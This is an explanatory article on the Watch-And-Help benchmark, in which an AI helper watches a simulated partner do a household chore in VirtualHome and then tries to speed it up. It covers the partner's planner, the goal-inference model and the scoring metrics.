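# Watch-And-Help: inferring a simulated person's goal and helping at home in VirtualHome

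## What is Watch-And-Help, and how is help scored?

Watch-And-Help is a test for AI agents that assist people with household chores. It runs in a simulated apartment with two characters. The partner has a chore to do, such as setting a dinner table, and the helper is the AI agent being tested. The helper first watches the partner do the whole chore once, without being told what the chore is. The simulator then puts both characters in a different apartment, where the partner starts the same chore and the helper tries to get it finished sooner. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) introduced the test in *Watch-And-Help*, presented at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They call the partner Alice and the helper Bob. A planning program controls the partner in most runs, but a person can also do so.

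Doing well takes two abilities, which Puig and colleagues call "social perception" and "collaborative planning". Social perception is working out what someone is trying to do from how they behave, and collaborative planning is choosing actions that fit the home and the other person's actions. Many tests of AI measure only social perception, usually by having a model read a story or watch a clip and then answer questions about a character's beliefs or aims. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, list 26 tests of social perception and mark only six as interactive, including Watch-And-Help. In their account, Watch-And-Help stands out because the helper has to show its understanding by working with the other person. In the helping stage, a correct guess about the goal improves the score only if it gets the plates to the table sooner.

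### Where the idea came from

The paper opens with a finding from Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello's *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006) that 18-month-olds readily help other people reach their goals, which requires both understanding the goal and wanting to help. In one task, according to the Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands* (2006), Warneken dropped a peg out of reach while hanging up clothes. In 84% of cases the children helped within ten seconds, before he had looked at them. They left the peg on the floor when he threw it down on purpose, so they were responding to whether he needed it.

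Researchers had already studied how machines can infer people's goals and how they can help people, mostly in separate settings. Studies of inferring goals from actions used toy worlds such as two-dimensional grids. Studies of robots that collaborate with people stayed largely in laboratories, and either gave both sides the goal in advance or drew it from a small set. Puig and colleagues wanted a large set of goals, a realistic home and long sequences of actions. They also wanted the helper to apply what it had learned in one home to another, which they say earlier work had not examined.

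In a simulator, a helper can make mistakes without damaging anything real, and a researcher can run the same dinner hundreds of times. *VirtualHome* (Puig Fernández, 2023), the doctoral thesis of Watch-And-Help's first author, gives safety and scale as the reasons for developing such agents in a simulator before putting them in real homes.

### The simulator

The original VirtualHome had no helpers. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) wanted to write household activities as programs, which are lists of simple steps that a robot could follow without common sense. For example, a robot told to "switch on the television and watch it from the sofa" must also be told to sit down first, which a person would infer. The researchers asked online workers to describe everyday chores and then rebuild the descriptions from ready-made blocks, in an interface adapted from a tool that teaches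 children to code. They collected 2,821 programs with an average of 11.6 steps. One program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch.

To act the programs out, they built a simulator in the game engine Unity, with six furnished homes averaging 357 objects each and animations for the 12 most frequent actions, such as walking, grabbing, opening and sitting. A character in this version followed a finished program and had complete information about the home. The character did not have to search for anything or consider anyone else's plans.

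VirtualHome-Social, the version built for Watch-And-Help, adds support for several characters acting in the same time step, each with its own limited view. The software includes the scripted partner, a planning program that pursues a goal and replans at every step, and an interface that lets a human player control the partner instead. It has seven apartments. Puig and colleagues compared the platform with nine others of the time. Only the cooking game Overcooked came with a built-in agent meant to behave like a person, and its kitchen is not a realistic home.

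### One task from demonstration to help

Each task consists of the partner's goal, a recorded demonstration in which the partner achieves it, and a new environment where the partner and helper work together. One goal in the paper is to have two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table.

In the Watch stage, the helper receives the demonstration, a sequence of states of the home paired with the partner's actions. For example, the partner might look through a cabinet, carry a plate to the table, return for another plate and then look for a glass. The simulator can produce video, but the 2021 helpers worked from a symbolic description of the visible objects, so they did not have to recognise a plate in an image.

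A planner generated the demonstrations, and each one ends with the goal achieved. The partner never forgets a glass halfway through or puts a plate in the fridge by mistake. *HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts Watch-And-Help among the household tests that assume the person is competent, an assumption that is false for many people who need help at home.

For the Help stage, the simulator loads a different apartment and shuffles the starting state, so the plates are no longer where they were. The partner knows the goal, but the helper has only what it inferred from the demonstration. At each step, the helper receives an observation and returns one action, while the partner also acts and then revises its plan based on what has changed. If the helper puts a plate on the table and the partner sees it there, the partner no longer has to fetch that plate. The episode ends as soon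 as the table holds two plates and a wine glass, no matter who put them there.

The two exchange no messages. Two later tests with similar names change the problem. *Communicative Watch-And-Help* lets agents talk, but according to *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), they receive a common goal at the start and don't need to infer it. *Online Watch-And-Help*, which *NOPA* (2023) introduced, drops the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal during the task.

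### What counts as a goal

A goal is a list of conditions on the final state of the home, called goal predicates, each with a count. In the paper's notation, the example above is written as ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1. Each goal has between two and eight predicates. They refer to classes of object, not particular items, so any two plates will do.

There are 30 types of predicate, in five sets that stand for five household activities:

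| Activity | Conditions available | Types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the dinner table | plate, fork, water glass, wine glass on the dinner table | 4 |
| Put away groceries | cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice, wine in the fridge | 7 |
| Prepare a meal | coffee pot, cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice, wine on the dinner table | 8 |
| Wash dishes | plate, fork, water glass, wine glass in the dishwasher | 4 |
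| Read a book | partner holds a book, partner sits on the sofa; cupcake, pudding, apple, juice, wine on the coffee table | 7 |

Sampling different predicates from one set gives partners different preferences, for example for wine glasses or water glasses at dinner. Puig and colleagues showed some larger goals in their conference talk, such as a table with three plates, three forks and three glasses.

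The sets share many objects, which makes the goal harder to infer than one would expect from the short list. A plate may be on its way to the table or the dishwasher, and an apple may belong in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table. Every object the partner can pick up for a goal appears in at least two activities, except the coffee pot and the book. Seeing what the partner picks up therefore narrows the options, but the helper usually has to see where the object ends up.

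Only the partner can satisfy two of the conditions, holding the book and sitting on the sofa. In a reading task, the helper can therefore at best bring the snacks and make the book easier to find.

Predicates describe only the final state, so the goal doesn't specify the order of work or the route. For example, someone setting the table can lay the glasses or the plates first.

### What the helper sees and can do

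The simulator represents the home as a scene graph. Each object is a node with a class and a state, and each edge records a spatial relation between two objects. For example, a plate on a table is two nodes joined by an edge. Each object also has a unique number that stays the same throughout an episode, so an agent can tell plate 12 from plate 52.

Each character sees only the part of the graph that covers its current room, excluding objects inside closed containers. An agent therefore keeps a belief, a probability distribution over where the unseen objects are. If an agent looking for a wine glass opens a cabinet and finds only an apple, it rules out that cabinet and shifts the probability to other places. The helper and the partner look in different places, so their beliefs come to differ.

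Agents can take high-level actions, such as walking towards a known place or grabbing, opening or putting down a particular object, and low-level actions, such as turning or moving a short way forward. A single high-level walk command can take several steps to complete, because a character covers only one metre per step. To interact with an object, an agent has to give the object's number, and the object has to be in sight, so the available actions change from step to step.

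An agent can choose from an average of 167 actions at each step. If that number stayed constant, there would be about 4.7 million different sequences of three actions, and an episode can last 250 steps. The agents in the 2021 paper therefore pick a subgoal first, instead of searching directly over actions. A subgoal is one condition to pursue now, such as getting plate 12 onto the table. The agents then work out the actions needed to achieve it. A planner that divides the work this way is called a hierarchical planner. Puig and colleagues use one to control the scripted partner and another to control their strongest helper.

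### Inferring a goal from actions

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The classic account of it is inverse planning. Instead of finding sensible actions for a given goal, as an ordinary planner does, the observer asks which goal would have made the person's actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, described this as running the principle of rationality in reverse, meaning the expectation that people choose efficient means to their ends, given what they believe. Tenenbaum later co-wrote Watch-And-Help.

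The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. In the form that Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, give for mental states in general, and written here for goals, it is:

P(goal | actions, states) ∝ P(actions | goal, states) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before the partner acted. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the partner had that goal.

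Suppose a helper thinks its partner is equally likely to want wine glasses on the table or in the dishwasher. The partner picks up a wine glass, which fits both goals, and then walks towards the table. If a reasonable partner would take that step 80% of the time when setting the table and 10% of the time when loading the dishwasher, the probability of table-setting rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. The likelihoods are deliberately kept below 100%, because if the model assumed perfect efficiency, the partner's first detour would rule out the true goal.

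Baker and colleagues tested the idea by showing people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asking what the figures were heading for. Inverse-planning models could account for the answers. The figures could see the entire maze, but a partner in an apartment can't see the whole apartment at once, which complicates the inference. Someone who opens the fridge and walks away with nothing may have been looking for wine and not found it. To interpret that action, an observer has to consider what the partner believed as well as what the partner wanted.

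The other difficulty is the amount of computation. To find how likely the actions are under each candidate goal, the observer has to plan as if it had that goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can become intractable in realistic settings, where the possible mental states are endless.

The goal-inference model in the 2021 Watch-And-Help paper is a neural network trained on demonstrations labelled with the true goal to predict the count of each of the 30 predicates. It does not use inverse planning or either of two methods often mentioned with it, inverse reinforcement learning and plan recognition. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes these two methods. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function under which the observed behaviour is close to optimal, while plan recognition uses optimal planning to choose among candidate goals.

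### Training and test tasks

Puig and colleagues provide 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. The helper sees the partner's true goal during training and can learn from it, but the goal is hidden during testing. Another 5,303 demonstrations are for goal inference alone and have no helping stage.

The split tests whether a helper can generalise to new apartments and new combinations of goal conditions. All demonstrations and training take place in five of the seven apartments. The other two are used only to test helping, so a trained helper watches in a familiar apartment and then works in one it has never seen. A helper may have trained often on goals that put plates or wine glasses on the dinner table, but never on one that asks for exactly two plates and one wine glass. Every type of condition in the test goals is among the 30.

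In the first test set, as in training, every goal stays within one activity. Goals in the second set combine predicates from two activities, such as putting groceries in the fridge and washing dishes. The second set is harder because no training goal combines forks in the dishwasher with juice in the fridge, and a model that has learned this pattern will misread a partner who wants both.

Both the starting positions and the planners involve chance, so the researchers ran each test task five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

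### The three scores

An episode succeeds if every condition in the partner's goal holds within 250 steps, and fails if even one is unmet. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed. On its own it is a poor measure of help, because the scripted partner can finish most tasks alone, so the rate can be high even if the helper does nothing.

Speedup measures the time saved. It is the number of steps the partner needs alone, divided by the number needed with the helper, minus one:

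speedup = L_alone / L_together − 1

The denominator in the paper's formula has the subscript "Bob", but the surrounding text makes clear that it is the length of the joint episode. If the partner takes 120 steps alone and 80 with help, the speedup is 120/80 − 1 = 0.5, which means the episode became a third shorter. A speedup of 1 would mean it took half as long. The speedup is negative if the helper makes the episode longer.

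The cumulative reward combines speed and success. Each step subtracts 0.004, and reaching the goal adds 1. A successful episode of T steps therefore scores 1 − 0.004 × T, so the 80-step episode scores 1 − 80 × 0.004 = 0.68. A failed episode lasts all 250 steps and scores −250 × 0.004 = −1.

| Steps alone | Steps with helper | Speedup | Reward with helper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
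| 120 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 120 | 160 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 240 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In both the first and last rows of these invented examples, help saves 40 steps and adds 0.16 to the reward that the partner would have earned alone. The speedup is much larger in the shorter task because it is relative to the task's length, whereas every saved step adds the same amount to the reward.

The reward also drops sharply at the time limit. An episode that succeeds on step 250 scores 0, and one that still lacks a single fork at that point scores −1. This gap equals the total penalty for using all 250 steps, so a few failures can cancel the gains from many quick successes. A bad helper can still get a positive reward. In the third row, the reward is 0.36, but the partner would have scored 0.52 alone. Puig and colleagues therefore report the partner's solo results next to those of every helper.

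All of these numbers come from counting steps and checking the final state. Hindrance, meaning anything a helper does that makes the partner's task slower, harder or impossible, affects them only through extra steps or a failed episode. A helper that blocks a doorway for five steps can therefore get the same score as one that takes five extra steps to find a glass.

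## How does the scripted partner decide what to do?

Every score in the test depends on how the scripted partner works. The partner is a program that is given its exact goal but not the locations of the objects. At each time step, it observes the room it is in and updates its belief about where the objects are. It then guesses where the unseen objects are, plans the rest of the chore as if the guess were true, and carries out the first action of the plan. The helper takes an action in the same step, and the partner then plans again from what it observes next.

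### Why a planner

Puig and colleagues scripted the partner instead of training a neural network to copy recordings of people doing chores. They thought a policy learned by copying would not reliably complete complex tasks when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. A policy is a rule, usually learned, that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Micah Carroll and colleagues had trained policies by copying people in 2019 for the cooking game Overcooked, where the whole kitchen fits on one screen. Someone setting a table in an apartment may have to search several rooms and cupboards first.

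A planner works out what to do from a goal, a description of the home and the rules for what each action does. It needs no recordings of people, so it can plan for a combination of goal conditions that nobody has demonstrated.

### What the partner believes about the home

The partner knows from the start which objects the apartment contains, so it can plan to fetch a particular plate that it has never seen.

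Before the partner has observed anything, it has a uniform belief about where each object is. It has no built-in knowledge of where people usually keep glasses, so it considers a wine glass as likely to be in the fridge as in a cabinet.

In their conference talk, Puig and colleagues show what happens to this belief when a cabinet turns out to hold an apple and no wine glass. The example has four possible places: a drawer, the fridge, the counter and the cabinet. Suppose the partner has not yet looked in the other three. With a uniform start, the numbers are:

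| | Drawer | Fridge | Counter | Cabinet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wine glass, before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Wine glass, after | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Apple, before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Apple, after | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The probability that the wine glass is in the cabinet drops from 25% to zero. The other three places share that 25% in proportion to their previous probabilities, so each rises to 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Looking inside the cabinet also shows where the apple is, which helps if the goal includes an apple.

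### Guessing a complete home

The planner needs a definite location for every object, but the partner's belief holds only probabilities for objects it hasn't seen. The partner therefore draws a place for each unseen object at random, according to those probabilities, and the planner treats the result as fact. If the draw puts the wine glass in the fridge, the partner plans to walk to the fridge and take the glass out. If the fridge turns out to be empty, the partner updates its belief to rule out the fridge and draws another place for the glass.

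The partner makes each plan as if it already knew where everything is, and it moves on to the next place when an object isn't where it assumed. It therefore ends up searching the apartment, although it never plans to search.

The partner keeps its guess about where an object is until an observation contradicts it, and only then picks a new location at random. Without this rule, it could head for the fridge to get a glass, guess one step later that the glass is in the drawer, and turn back. Suppose the fridge is six metres away and the partner moves one metre per step. If it picked again among three equally likely locations at each of the last five steps, the chance of picking the fridge every time would be (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%.

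### Choosing a subgoal with Monte Carlo tree search

Puig and colleagues illustrate the upper level of the hierarchical planner, which picks the subgoals, with a goal that asks for two plates on the dinner table. In the sampled home the plates are objects 12 and 52, the table is object 31, and neither plate is on it. The planner takes the conditions that are still unmet and keeps those that the partner could achieve in the sampled home. Two possible subgoals remain:

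{ON(12, 31), ON(52, 31)}

Any plate can satisfy the goal, but each subgoal specifies a particular one because the lower level can only find actions for picking up a specific object.

What the upper level has to settle here is the order. Suppose, with invented distances, that plate 12 is 2 metres from the partner and 6 from the table, while plate 52 is 5 metres from the partner and 3 from the table. If the partner carries one plate at a time, the walking adds up as follows:

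| Order | First plate | Second plate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, then 52 | 2 + 6 | 3 + 3 | 14 metres |
| 52, then 12 | 5 + 3 | 6 + 6 | 20 metres |

A program can check both orders of two subgoals, but eight subgoals have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and the partner has to choose again at every step. It therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out a limited number of possible futures and concentrates on the ones that have gone well so far. "Monte Carlo" refers to the method's random draws, and the "tree" is its branching record of the choices it has tried.

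UT Austin's *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a set of course notes, divides each trial run into four parts:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present situation, the program follows branches already in the tree until it reaches a point with an untried option.
2. **Expansion.** It adds one untried option to the tree, such as fetching plate 52 first.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the run quickly with random choices. This part of the run is a rollout. It can continue to the end of the task, or stop early and use an estimate of how good the situation is by then.
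4. **Backup.** It works the result into the average of every branch the run passed through, back to the start.

The program does all of this in its internal copy of the home, without moving any plates in the apartment. After a number of runs, it can compare the branches' averages.

The selection part has to balance two needs. Repeating the choice with the best average gives a more precise estimate of it, but a choice that did badly in its only run may have been unlucky. A common selection rule, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), adds a bonus for choices with few runs:

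score = average result + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of runs so far, n is the number that began with this choice, and c is the exploration coefficient. Suppose that after ten runs, seven began with plate 12 and averaged 0.7, and three began with plate 52 and averaged 0.6. If c is 0.5, plate 12 scores 0.99 and plate 52 scores 1.04, so the next run begins with plate 52 despite its lower average. If c is 0.1, the scores are 0.76 and 0.69, so the next run begins with plate 12. The Watch-And-Help paper lists exploration coefficients among the planner's settings, which fits a rule of this kind, but it does not name the rule it uses.

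### Finding the actions by working backwards

Suppose the search chooses ON(12, 31), plate 12 on the table. The lower level now has to turn this into actions, and it does so by regression planning, which starts at the desired result and works backwards. With plate 12 in view across the room, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Putting plate 12 on table 31 would achieve the subgoal. To do that, the partner must be holding the plate and standing at the table.
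2. To be holding the plate, the partner must grab it, and to grab it, the partner must be close to it.
3. To get close, the partner must walk to the plate. It can do that now, so the search stops.

The partner's plan, in order, is to walk to the plate, grab it, walk to the table and put it down. If the plate is inside a closed cabinet in the sampled home, the partner must first walk to the cabinet and open it. The conference talk includes a similar plan for loading a dishwasher, which begins with walking to a glass, grabbing it and walking to the dishwasher.

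Working backwards saves effort because the search considers only actions that produce something the plan needs. A search that started from the partner's position would consider about 167 actions at the first step, including opening each cupboard in sight, and most of them would have nothing to do with the subgoal.

For this to work, the planner must know what each action requires and what it changes. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022), which reuses the regression planner from Watch-And-Help, counts this knowledge as part of the planner's privileged information, which a learning agent would not have. The researchers used the planner to generate 20,000 example runs and trained a policy built on the language model GPT-2 to imitate them. Their version of the planner stays with one subtask until it is finished, whereas the Watch-And-Help partner searches over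 its subgoals again at every step.

### One action, then a new plan

The partner carries out only the first action of its plan. In the example, it walks one metre towards plate 12, and then the cycle begins again with a new observation.

If nothing relevant has changed, the new plan usually continues the old one. The plan changes when the partner learns that its picture of the home was wrong, for example when it opens a cabinet and plate 52 is not there. It also changes when the partner sees something the helper has done, such as putting plate 52 on the table.

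The partner coordinates with the helper only through this replanning. It consists of a belief about objects and a two-level planner, neither of which predicts the helper's actions or goals. If the helper moves a plate in another room, the partner keeps planning with the plate's old location until it sees something that contradicts that location.

### The rule for closing containers

None of the 30 goal conditions requires a closed cabinet, so a planner that only pursued the goal would leave doors open. Puig and colleagues therefore added a hand-written rule for closing containers. The partner closes a container if it finds nothing inside that is needed for the goal, or once it has taken out or put in everything it planned to. They report that this made the partner behave more like a person at home.

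Puig and colleagues treat closing differently in their conference talk. Their slides list a closed dishwasher as a condition of the task, along with a cup and a glass inside it, and the planner makes closing the dishwasher the last subgoal.

Closing a door uses a step, like any other action, and hides the contents again. The partner's belief still includes what it saw, but a helper who enters the kitchen later has to open the cabinet to learn what is inside.

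### Speed and settings

Replanning takes 0.05 seconds on average, which Puig and colleagues attribute to the two-level design. In an episode that runs to the limit of 250 steps, the partner therefore spends only about 12.5 seconds planning. The simulator runs at ten actions per second in a single process, so the partner can keep up with a person or a helper program in real time.

The plans are reasonably efficient but not always the best possible. Puig and colleagues call this bounded rationality, meaning that decisions are sensible given limited time and computation. The number of simulations, the maximum length of a rollout and the exploration coefficients control how close the planner comes to the best plan. More simulations give better estimates of each choice, and longer rollouts include later consequences. In the example with the two plates, the first delivery takes 8 metres of walking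 in either order, so a rollout that ended there would give both orders the same score. The difference appears only in a longer rollout that includes the second trip, which is 12 metres if the partner starts with plate 52 and 6 metres if it starts with the other plate.

The partner also draws object locations at random and uses random rollouts in its search, so it can take different routes through the same apartment even with the same goal.

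Neither the paper nor the documentation for the public code gives values for the three settings. In the documentation, Puig and colleagues list search values of 24, 50 and 40, but these are for a helper that combines planning with a learned policy. The command that runs the partner alone sets no search options. The same command generates new demonstrations for the Watch stage, so the person the helper watches and the partner it later assists use the same kind of planner.

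Later projects have reused the planner. *NOPA* uses it to control the partner in Online Watch-And-Help, and also inside the helper to predict what the partner would do next under each possible goal. In *GOMA* (2024), a study of helpers that communicate, the Monte Carlo tree search planner from VirtualHome controls the simulated person, who can also ask for help by revealing some goal conditions and answer the helper's questions.

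## How well can a goal be inferred from one demonstration?

When the partner's goal involved only one household activity, Puig and colleagues' goal-inference model found 96% of the goal's conditions after one demonstration, and 85% of the conditions it predicted were right. When the goal combined two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, these figures fell to 64% and 68%.

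### From a demonstration to 30 counts

The model receives the demonstration as a series of symbolic states, one for each time step. From these it has to produce a goal such as two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. It does this in four steps:

1. At each time step, a Transformer turns the visible objects into vectors, which are lists of 128 numbers. A Transformer is a neural network in which every item in a collection can affect how the network represents the others, so the vector for a plate can depend on the table beside it. The model averages the object vectors into one vector for the time step.
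2. An LSTM (long short-term memory), a network for sequences, reads these vectors in order. It carries a memory from one time step to the next, so its output at step 40 can still reflect a plate that the partner picked up at step 20.
3. The model averages the LSTM's outputs over the whole demonstration. Long and short demonstrations therefore both end up as 128 numbers.
4. Thirty classifiers, one for each type of goal predicate, use this average to predict a count. In the example, the classifier for plates on the dinner table should give 2, the one for wine glasses on the dinner table should give 1, and the other 28 should give 0.

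Training adjusts the network until its predicted counts are close to the true counts for labelled demonstrations, including the 5,303 that Puig and colleagues made only for training. The model learns what demonstrations of each goal tend to look like, so it depends heavily on which goals are in the training data.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the partner wants two plates and one wine glass on the table, and the model predicts two plates, one water glass and one fork. If each object is counted separately, two of the model's four predictions are right.

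Precision is the share of the predictions that are right, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the true goal that the model predicted, here 2/3 = 0.67. A helper that acts on these predictions puts unwanted things on the table when precision is low, and leaves its partner to fetch the missing things alone when recall is low.

F1 combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

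In the example, F1 is 2 × (2/4 × 2/3) / (2/4 + 2/3), or about 0.57. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high F1 by predicting every possible condition.

Puig and colleagues report precision and recall but not F1, so the F1 scores in the table are calculated from their figures. They don't specify whether predicting one plate instead of two earns partial credit. The last two columns show how many conditions the model would miss and how many it would wrongly add for every 100 true ones, assuming the scores were calculated over all the test's conditions together.

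| Input to the model | Activities in the goal | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed | Wrongly added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All states | One | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 4 | 17 |
| Last state only | One | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 25 | 20 |
| Partner's actions | One | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| None (chance) | One | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 91 | 104 |
| All states | Two | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 36 | 30 |

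In the first row, most errors are additions. The model is about four times as likely to add a fork the partner doesn't want as to omit a plate the partner wants.

The second row gives the results when the model sees only the last state, which tests whether it needs the full demonstration. It misses 25 conditions in 100 instead of 4, but adds only slightly more wrong ones. It probably misses more because a single view doesn't show what the partner moved. A wine glass on the table may be part of the goal or may have been there from the start. The full demonstration shows the partner putting the glass there, although the model still has to pick out that change from everything else in view.

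### Why the partner's actions give the goal away

Precision and recall both reach 0.99 when the input is the partner's actions. Puig and colleagues don't explain why the figures are so high, but the design of the test suggests a reason.

An action in the simulator specifies the objects involved. If the partner puts plate 12 on dinner table 31, the action contains nearly everything in the condition ON(plate, dinnertable). A second action of the same kind raises the count to two. A short program that counted these actions by object and destination would probably infer most of the goals correctly, without representing why someone might want plates on a table.

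This shortcut depends on how the demonstrator behaves. The planner in the demonstrations works efficiently towards its goal and always completes it, so it is unlikely to put a plate anywhere the goal doesn't require. A person might put a plate on the dinner table just to free a hand, and the program would count that plate as part of the goal.

The closed vocabulary of only 30 possible conditions also makes the goal easier to infer, because it rules out goals such as putting a glass on a windowsill or clearing the table.

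The score of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could infer a purpose that the actions don't make clear. A robot in a real home would also have to recognise the actions from camera images first, and any recognition mistakes would carry over into the inferred goal. Inferring the goal from states is a harder test because the model has to find the relevant changes itself, but the simulator still supplies the correct identity and condition of every visible object.

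### Why mixed activities are harder

Puig and colleagues attribute the fall on mixed activities to the model overfitting to the combinations of predicates it had seen in training. Overfitting means learning features of the training data that don't hold elsewhere.

The training data also lacked the exact combinations of conditions in the easier test set, yet the model's recall on that set was 0.96. It could evidently handle a new selection of plates, forks and glasses for a dinner table. Its scores fell when a goal combined two activities, which suggests that it had learned which conditions belong to the same activity.

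This pattern is hard to keep out of the 30 classifiers' predictions, because they all use the same 128 numbers as input. Evidence for dishwashing can change those numbers in a way that also lowers the predicted count for juice in the fridge.

A model that recognised one of two equally large activities perfectly and missed the other would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The actual model had a recall of 0.64, so it must often have found conditions from both activities. Its precision of 0.68 means it also added many wrong ones. It may have filled in conditions that usually accompany the ones it recognised, but the published scores don't show which conditions it added.

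Averaging over time may also have contributed, because when a demonstration contains two activities, the steps for each make up a smaller part of the average. Puig and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by reporting how the version with actions as input scored on mixed activities. Counting the objects that the partner puts down works for any combination of goals, so a much lower score would have suggested that the model had learned specific combinations. If the score had stayed near 0.99, the difficulty would more likely have been in reading the states.

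*Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) reports a similar weakness on other data. When the training data left out some pairings between a short-term intention and the broader goal it serves, accuracy on the broader goal fell from 77.5% to 53.9%. A comparison model's accuracy fell slightly more, from 77.3% to 53.1%, so the design of the network made little difference.

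The accuracy of predictions about the person's next step hardly changed in the same test. The correct step was among the model's top five guesses 81.5% of the time with familiar pairings and 81.1% with new ones. The paper's explanation is that actions follow one another in much the same way whatever the goal, even when the combination that makes up the goal is new. A model can therefore predict someone's next step well and still be wrong about their goal.

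### Estimating the activity from the next action

Shi, Bürkner and Bulling (2023), in *Inferring Human Intentions from Predicted Action Probabilities*, used the Watch-And-Help demonstrations to study how certain an inference about a person's goal is. They trained one neural network per activity to predict the next action from the previous ones, then ran each test demonstration through all the networks. If the network for groceries keeps giving a high probability to the partner's next action, this is evidence that the partner is putting away groceries.

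Starting with no preference for any activity, a Bayesian model then combines the predictions into a weight for each one, with a range of uncertainty. The result is less detailed than a full goal because Shi and colleagues left out the individual conditions. A helper could learn that the partner is loading the dishwasher, but not how many forks should go in.

Shi and colleagues report results for three activities: filling the fridge, loading the dishwasher and reading a book. The demonstrations don't belong to different people, so the researchers grouped them into 92 artificial users. For most users, the true activity received the largest weight. Loading the dishwasher was the hardest to recognise, and for nine users its weight exceeded that of reading by less than 0.07. The researchers suggest that the actions in those demonstrations were less distinctive, whereas opening the fridge is a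 strong sign that someone is putting away groceries.

On average, the true activity was already the leading prediction after the first 20% of the actions, although the uncertainty was still large. An early guess would be useful to a helper that has to act while its partner is still working.

The weights are not quite what they seem. The model calculates the probability of each action as follows:

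P(action) = sum over activities of weight(activity) × P(action | activity)

The sum applies to each action separately, so the formula allows consecutive actions to come from different activities. A weight is therefore closer to an activity's share of the actions than to the probability that the partner is doing that activity.

Suppose there are only two possible activities, and each of ten observed actions has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.4 under the second. If the partner must be doing one or the other throughout, Bayes' rule applied to all ten actions gives the first activity a probability of about 98%. Its average weight under the formula above is only about 0.76, so a small lead in weight can go with fairly strong evidence.

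### Replacing the Transformer with a graph network

Because the simulator already represents a home as a scene graph, Werbke's bachelor's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Inferring Other Agents' Goal in Collaborative Environments Using Graphs* (2024), replaced the Transformer with a graph neural network. The network passes information along the graph's edges, so its vector for a plate directly includes information from the objects that the plate touches or lies inside. Werbke used the objects' positions to create five types of edge: inside, touching, above, below, and close (within 1.5 metres).

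The original code needed more memory than the available machines had, and Werbke could not fully reconstruct how its final part counted the predicates. The new network instead predicted one of the five activities, which should be easier than predicting 30 counts. Its best version was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Averaged over the five activities, precision was 0.30 and recall was 0.17. It never correctly identified two of the activities, but it identified 72% of the cases of another.

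Overfitting was the main problem. The network's error fell on the training data but not on the validation data. Some activities were much more common than others in the training set, and early versions of the network tended to predict two of them regardless of the demonstration. Werbke balanced the data by keeping only the first 600 demonstrations of each activity. This left at most 3,000 of the 5,303 demonstrations, which probably made overfitting harder to avoid.

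The thesis also compares different sets of edges:

| Edges in the graph | Correct activity |
| --- | --- |
| All five types | 42% |
| All except close | 30% |
| Touching only | 30% |
| Inside and touching | 22% |

Werbke concludes that the choice of edges affects performance. The evidence is weak, because each row comes from a single round of training and all the versions overfitted. Adding the inside relation to the touching relation made the result worse, even though it gave the network more information. The scores also don't show whether a graph network is better or worse than the Transformer, since the two models predicted different things. Werbke likewise writes that a closer comparison would first require solving the overfitting.

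Graph networks have worked better on related problems. *Gaze-Guided Graph Neural Network for Action Anticipation Conditioned on Intention* (Ozdel, Rong and colleagues, 2024) used one to recognise 18 activities in 185 VirtualHome videos, and reports a 7% improvement in accuracy over earlier methods. The researchers recorded where people looked while watching the videos and built the graph from those parts of the picture. The gaze data therefore helped pick out the relevant parts, whereas Werbke's network received every object in the apartment.

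*Neuro-Symbolic Graph Transformers for Hierarchical Intention Recognition from Multimodal Human Activity Sequences* (Soleimani, Chibani and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people and a newer design that adds a graph to the Transformer. The graph connects types of action that can follow each other or serve the same purpose, and it influences which moments in a recording the Transformer relates to one another. The full model had the highest joint accuracy of the models compared when tested on pairs of intentions that were absent from training.

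### Related tests since 2024

Newer tests related to the Watch stage mostly use different questions rather than requiring the same 30 counts. *MMToM-QA* (2024) has 300 questions about the goals of a person searching for things in household videos. Each question has two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time, compared with the chance scores of 0.08 and 0.09 in Watch-And-Help. Zhang and colleagues tested their language-model approach to goal inference on Online Watch-And-Help, not on the original Watch stage.

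*HINT-Plan* (2026) also uses VirtualHome, but its vision-language model, which takes both images and text, has to infer what a person intends when the end of the activity is missing. In one case, the person switches on the coffee maker, and the model should infer that they will take the coffee to the kitchen table and sit down to drink it. The demonstrations in *Watch-And-Help* (2021) continue until the goal is complete, so its model never had to predict an ending.

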